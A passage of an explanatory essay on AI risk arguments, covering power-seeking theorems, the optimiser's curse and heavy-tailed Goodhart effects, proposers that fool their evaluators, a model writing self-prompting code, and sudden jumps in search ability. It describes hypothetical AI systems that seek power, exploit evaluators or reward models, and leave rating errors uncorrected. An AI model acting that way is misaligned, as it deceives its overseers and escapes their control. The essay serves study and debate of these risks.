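Turner and colleagues noted that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite worlds, and that counting reward functions doesn't account for designers' efforts to choose a good one. They conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but didn't prove it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. He has since cautioned against using the original theorem as evidence about trained systems. He argues that rewards reshape a network's computation during training, and that the resulting network need not be trying to maximise reward.

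Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows how easily the count of final states can change. In the robot example, we could replace the off state with ten connected rest states, where the robot only counts sheep and can never leave. There are now 13 final states, and the highest reward falls on a rest state in 10 cases out of 13. If the count predicted behaviour, engineers could make agents harmless by telling them about the option of counting sheep. If a sensible agent would treat the ten rest states much like a single off state, then we can learn little about shutdown from counting states either.

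Thorstad also objects that a subgoal can be useful without being worth pursuing regardless of the consequences. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. To show that AI systems would disempower humanity, one has to show that they would want power enough to accept that result.

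The argument can hold without the theorem. A search avoids robbing the bank only if its goal specification counts the harm, and a specification that mentions only clean water does not. The case for convergent subgoals is therefore strongest for ambitious, long-term goals with serious omissions, and weak for a trip to the grocery store. Thorstad doubts that capable systems would have such crude goals. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence that language models don't interpret requests absurdly literally, but it is weak evidence about how they would plan, because a model can recognise an objection in conversation without giving it enough weight when it acts.

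### Plans that score better than they are

A shopper who picks the store with the lowest of a dozen listed prices is more likely to end up with a wrong listing than one who picks a store at random. A mistakenly low price makes a store look attractive, so choosing the best-looking option also selects for errors. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. The article *Optimizer's curse* gives their example of three options that are all worth exactly zero, where each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

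A search over plans has the same problem, and comparing more plans makes it worse. Suppose each plan's score is the sum of its true value and an error, which are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. Because the two vary equally, on average half of a high score is value and half is error. The highest-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8. The highest-scoring of a million scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

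Searching harder still finds better plans in this case, although the overestimate grows from about 1.8 to 3.4. A planner can remove the overestimate by halving every score if the size of its errors is known. The correction can change which plan comes first only if some plans are easier to judge than others. For example, a plan that scores 4 with an error variance of 0.25 is worth 3.2 on average, more than a plan that scores 5 with an error variance of 1, which is worth 2.5.

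Errors with a heavy tail can remove the gain. A heavy tail means that enormous errors are rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance that a plan's error exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1, while true values still follow a standard normal distribution. The table shows the average true value of the highest-scoring plan.

| Plans compared | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
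|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | about 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0.003 |

With a million plans, the winner usually has an error of around a thousand, so a few points of true value make almost no difference to which plan wins. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the contrast by how each kind of distribution produces a high total. Under normal distributions, a very high value and a very large error are both so rare that a high score usually combines a moderate amount of each. With heavy-tailed errors, one huge mistake is the easiest way to reach a high score. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.)

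In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that if a score's errors are heavy-tailed, independent of true value, and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, then raising the required score far enough leaves the accepted options no better on average than a random one. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, raising the required score increases the average value of the accepted options without limit.

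They also tested two reward models, networks trained on human judgements to score a language model's answers. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normal. A targeted search for high-scoring text found no score above about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3. Both models' scores therefore seem to have light tails, though the models were small and future ones may differ.

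The assumption of independence is harder to defend. A critical review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives the example of an expert who judges research proposals. The expert's ordinary mistakes may be roughly random, but a proposal designed to manipulate the expert could get a high score however bad it was. A strong search can find such proposals, so treating the expert's errors as independent noise may understate the danger. Independence can also fail in a way that helps, since a good plan may be unusually easy to check, as is clearest with a formal proof.

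This argument depends on the search selecting strongly among plans, but the search doesn't have to list them one by one. For example, the shopper who rules out most stores by their opening hours will still end up at a closed store if it is wrongly listed as open late.

### Should a system aim for high scores?

Turner argued in 2022 that designers should avoid systems whose aim is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. Suppose people who want diamonds build a system with a proposer, which suggests plans, and an evaluator, which estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the proposer aims only for high estimates, a plan that makes the evaluator return an enormous number by mistake serves that aim better than one that produces a warehouse full of diamonds. Turner was about 95 per cent confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand an intelligent proposer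 that was trying to fool it.

Turner's alternative is a system that wants diamonds. He compares two schoolchildren, one who cares about working hard and one who cares about whether his mother would judge that he works hard. Only the second child has a reason to deceive her. The first child can still think of a few plans, rate them and choose the best, but he uses the ratings to help him work hard and doesn't try to get the highest rating possible. Turner says he usually considers at most three plans himself.

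Critics replied that wanting the right thing doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a system that values diamonds finds a cheaper manufacturing process that leaves impurities in the stones. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be, and its search for efficiency pushes it towards whatever its concept of a diamond allows. A defender of Turner's view answered that the system would try to avoid mistakes about diamonds, because mistakes would mean fewer diamonds. The critic's point still holds for the designers, because the system would be protecting its own concept of a diamond, which may differ from theirs.

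Another objection was that a system that doesn't maximise would lose to one that does. Turner thought the opposite was more likely, because a maximiser has to examine the most misleading plans possible and spend effort defending itself against them. But the commenter pointed out that people fall for cults and strange ideologies, sometimes while honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner accepted this as evidence that misleading ideas are more common than he had thought.

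Turner's distinction matters for safety. A system that aims for diamonds has a reason to double-check a plan that looks too good, while a system that aims for high scores has a reason to leave an error in the rating uncorrected. But double-checking requires an independent source of information, and the optimiser's curse affects predictions as well as ratings, so even a planner with perfectly good goals will favour plans whose results its world model overestimates.

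Designers can also limit how much a system gains from fooling its evaluator. According to FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model whose output is the system's training signal than one that plays no part in what the system is optimising for, such as a tool that inspects it for inner search.

### Dangerous plans without a dangerous planner

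The arguments so far concern systems with aims of their own. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay by a writer known as Veedrac, the danger comes from a language model that has no wants or memory and only answers questions. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

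To write this program, the model only needs to have learned that models like it can write working code, and that trying many ideas at once is an effective way to get paperclips. It doesn't need a hidden motive. The user in the story reads the program and decides not to run it. If they had run it, it might have crashed or ordered too many paperclips. Veedrac also describes a worse outcome, in which copies of the model improve the program until it coordinates thousands of others.

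The argument assumes that the most effective plans for open-ended requests are often dangerous, that the system is good enough to find them, and that someone carries them out. It depends on general-purpose search only in the broad sense. Evidence that language models rely on learned rules wouldn't refute it, because the imaginary model is itself a collection of specialised tricks and memorised facts.

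The first assumption is the most doubtful. A commenter argued that an extremely precise measurement could be harmless because its output would only be a number on paper. The reply was that such a task is safe because it allows so few different solutions. That seems right, but it also means the danger depends on how open-ended the request is and how far the system goes beyond ordinary answers. A model that has learned what people usually mean by "a better way" may give an ordinary answer, such as suggesting a wholesaler.

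A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also objected to treating agency as independent of the power to optimise. A system that can produce excellent plans for a wide range of goals may already have many of the abilities that make agents dangerous. If so, Veedrac's harmless planner would be harder to build, but its plans would be no safer.

The main safeguard in the story is the user's decision not to run the program. It protects people only if they read and understand what the model proposes, which is easy with a ten-line script and much harder with a thousand-step plan. People lose this check when they let a model run its own code.

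### A sudden jump in ability

A comment under *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* mentions the possibility that a network could suddenly "grok" general search and rapidly become more capable. In grokking, which has been seen in some small networks, a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly learns to solve new ones.

The argument assumes that a network can acquire a good world model and many specialised skills before it has a general way to combine them. Once training produces a working search, the network can apply it to all those skills at once. An incomplete search may be useless, as Hubinger and colleagues pointed out, so performance might hardly change until the search is complete. The argument therefore requires a single mechanism that serves many tasks and becomes useful over a short period of training, not just a gradual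 improvement in planning.

Most of the evidence so far points to gradual growth. Larger Qwen models planned ahead more reliably when choosing between "a" and "an", and no study found one planner behind all of a language model's abilities. There seems to be plenty of room between pure rules and general search for partial searches that are useful in some situations.

Two results leave open the possibility of a sudden jump in ability. Xu and colleagues' models very quickly learned to trace much longer paths once they could write out the intermediate steps, though this was a narrow skill. Among the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, solved far more planning problems than GPT-4.1, but comparing finished models can't show whether an ability appeared gradually or suddenly during training.

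Performance can also jump without a new mechanism. Under Lu and colleagues' formula, a model with a 90 per cent chance of keeping the branch it needs at each choice almost never solves a problem with 50 choices and one solution, but with a 99 per cent chance it would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Steady progress on individual steps could therefore look like a sudden breakthrough to someone who only sees whether long projects succeed. This might be almost as serious for safety as a true jump, but engineers could predict it by measuring reliability on shorter tasks.

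### Would systems made of rules be safer?

In the same post, Vendrov suggests that networks made of learned rules might be safer if the danger comes mostly from search, and that they might also be more predictable. Researchers often prefer programs with simple, readable mechanisms, but a simple mechanism can behave in complicated ways. One example is the rule that halves a whole number if it's even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Repeating this takes 26 down to 1 in 10 steps, but 27 takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way.

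A search for the best plan under a simple goal could be hard to predict, because a small change in the situation can lead to a completely different plan. Vendrov thinks that, at a given level of ability, search is probably more brittle than a process that adjusts its behaviour as it goes, as a thermostat does. A network trained end to end might therefore be safer than an AI tool that writes programs on request, since the programs would reflect human programmers' preference for explicit search with simple goals. Vendrov is unsure how true this is, and accepts that both kinds of system could be lethal if they were capable enough.

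Comparing systems at the same level of ability makes it harder to argue that rules are safer. Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen’s Shortform* that systems whose goals change with the situation are also potentially dangerous if they can carry out long-term plans competently. Someone who ignored free money every Tuesday would regret it on Wednesday and try to break the habit. A system with long-term goals would likewise have a reason to remove inconsistencies that interfered with those goals, though Gillen is unsure how hard that would be. In *ricraz’s Shortform*, the forum writer ricraz also sees a spectrum from heuristic to agent, and suggests that many simple heuristics together may produce an agent that pursues goals.

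A system made of rules is also harder to correct, because it has no single goal input for engineers to change. Even the small maze network kept heading for the corner when researchers tried to remove that goal.

Learned rules can restrain a search, as the late layers of Leela's network do when they replace a winning sacrifice with a quiet move. This caution was a side effect of training on ordinary positions, and it caused mistakes in unusual ones. A more powerful AI system with this kind of restraint could be careful in familiar situations but reckless in new ones, where people would have the least experience of how it behaves.
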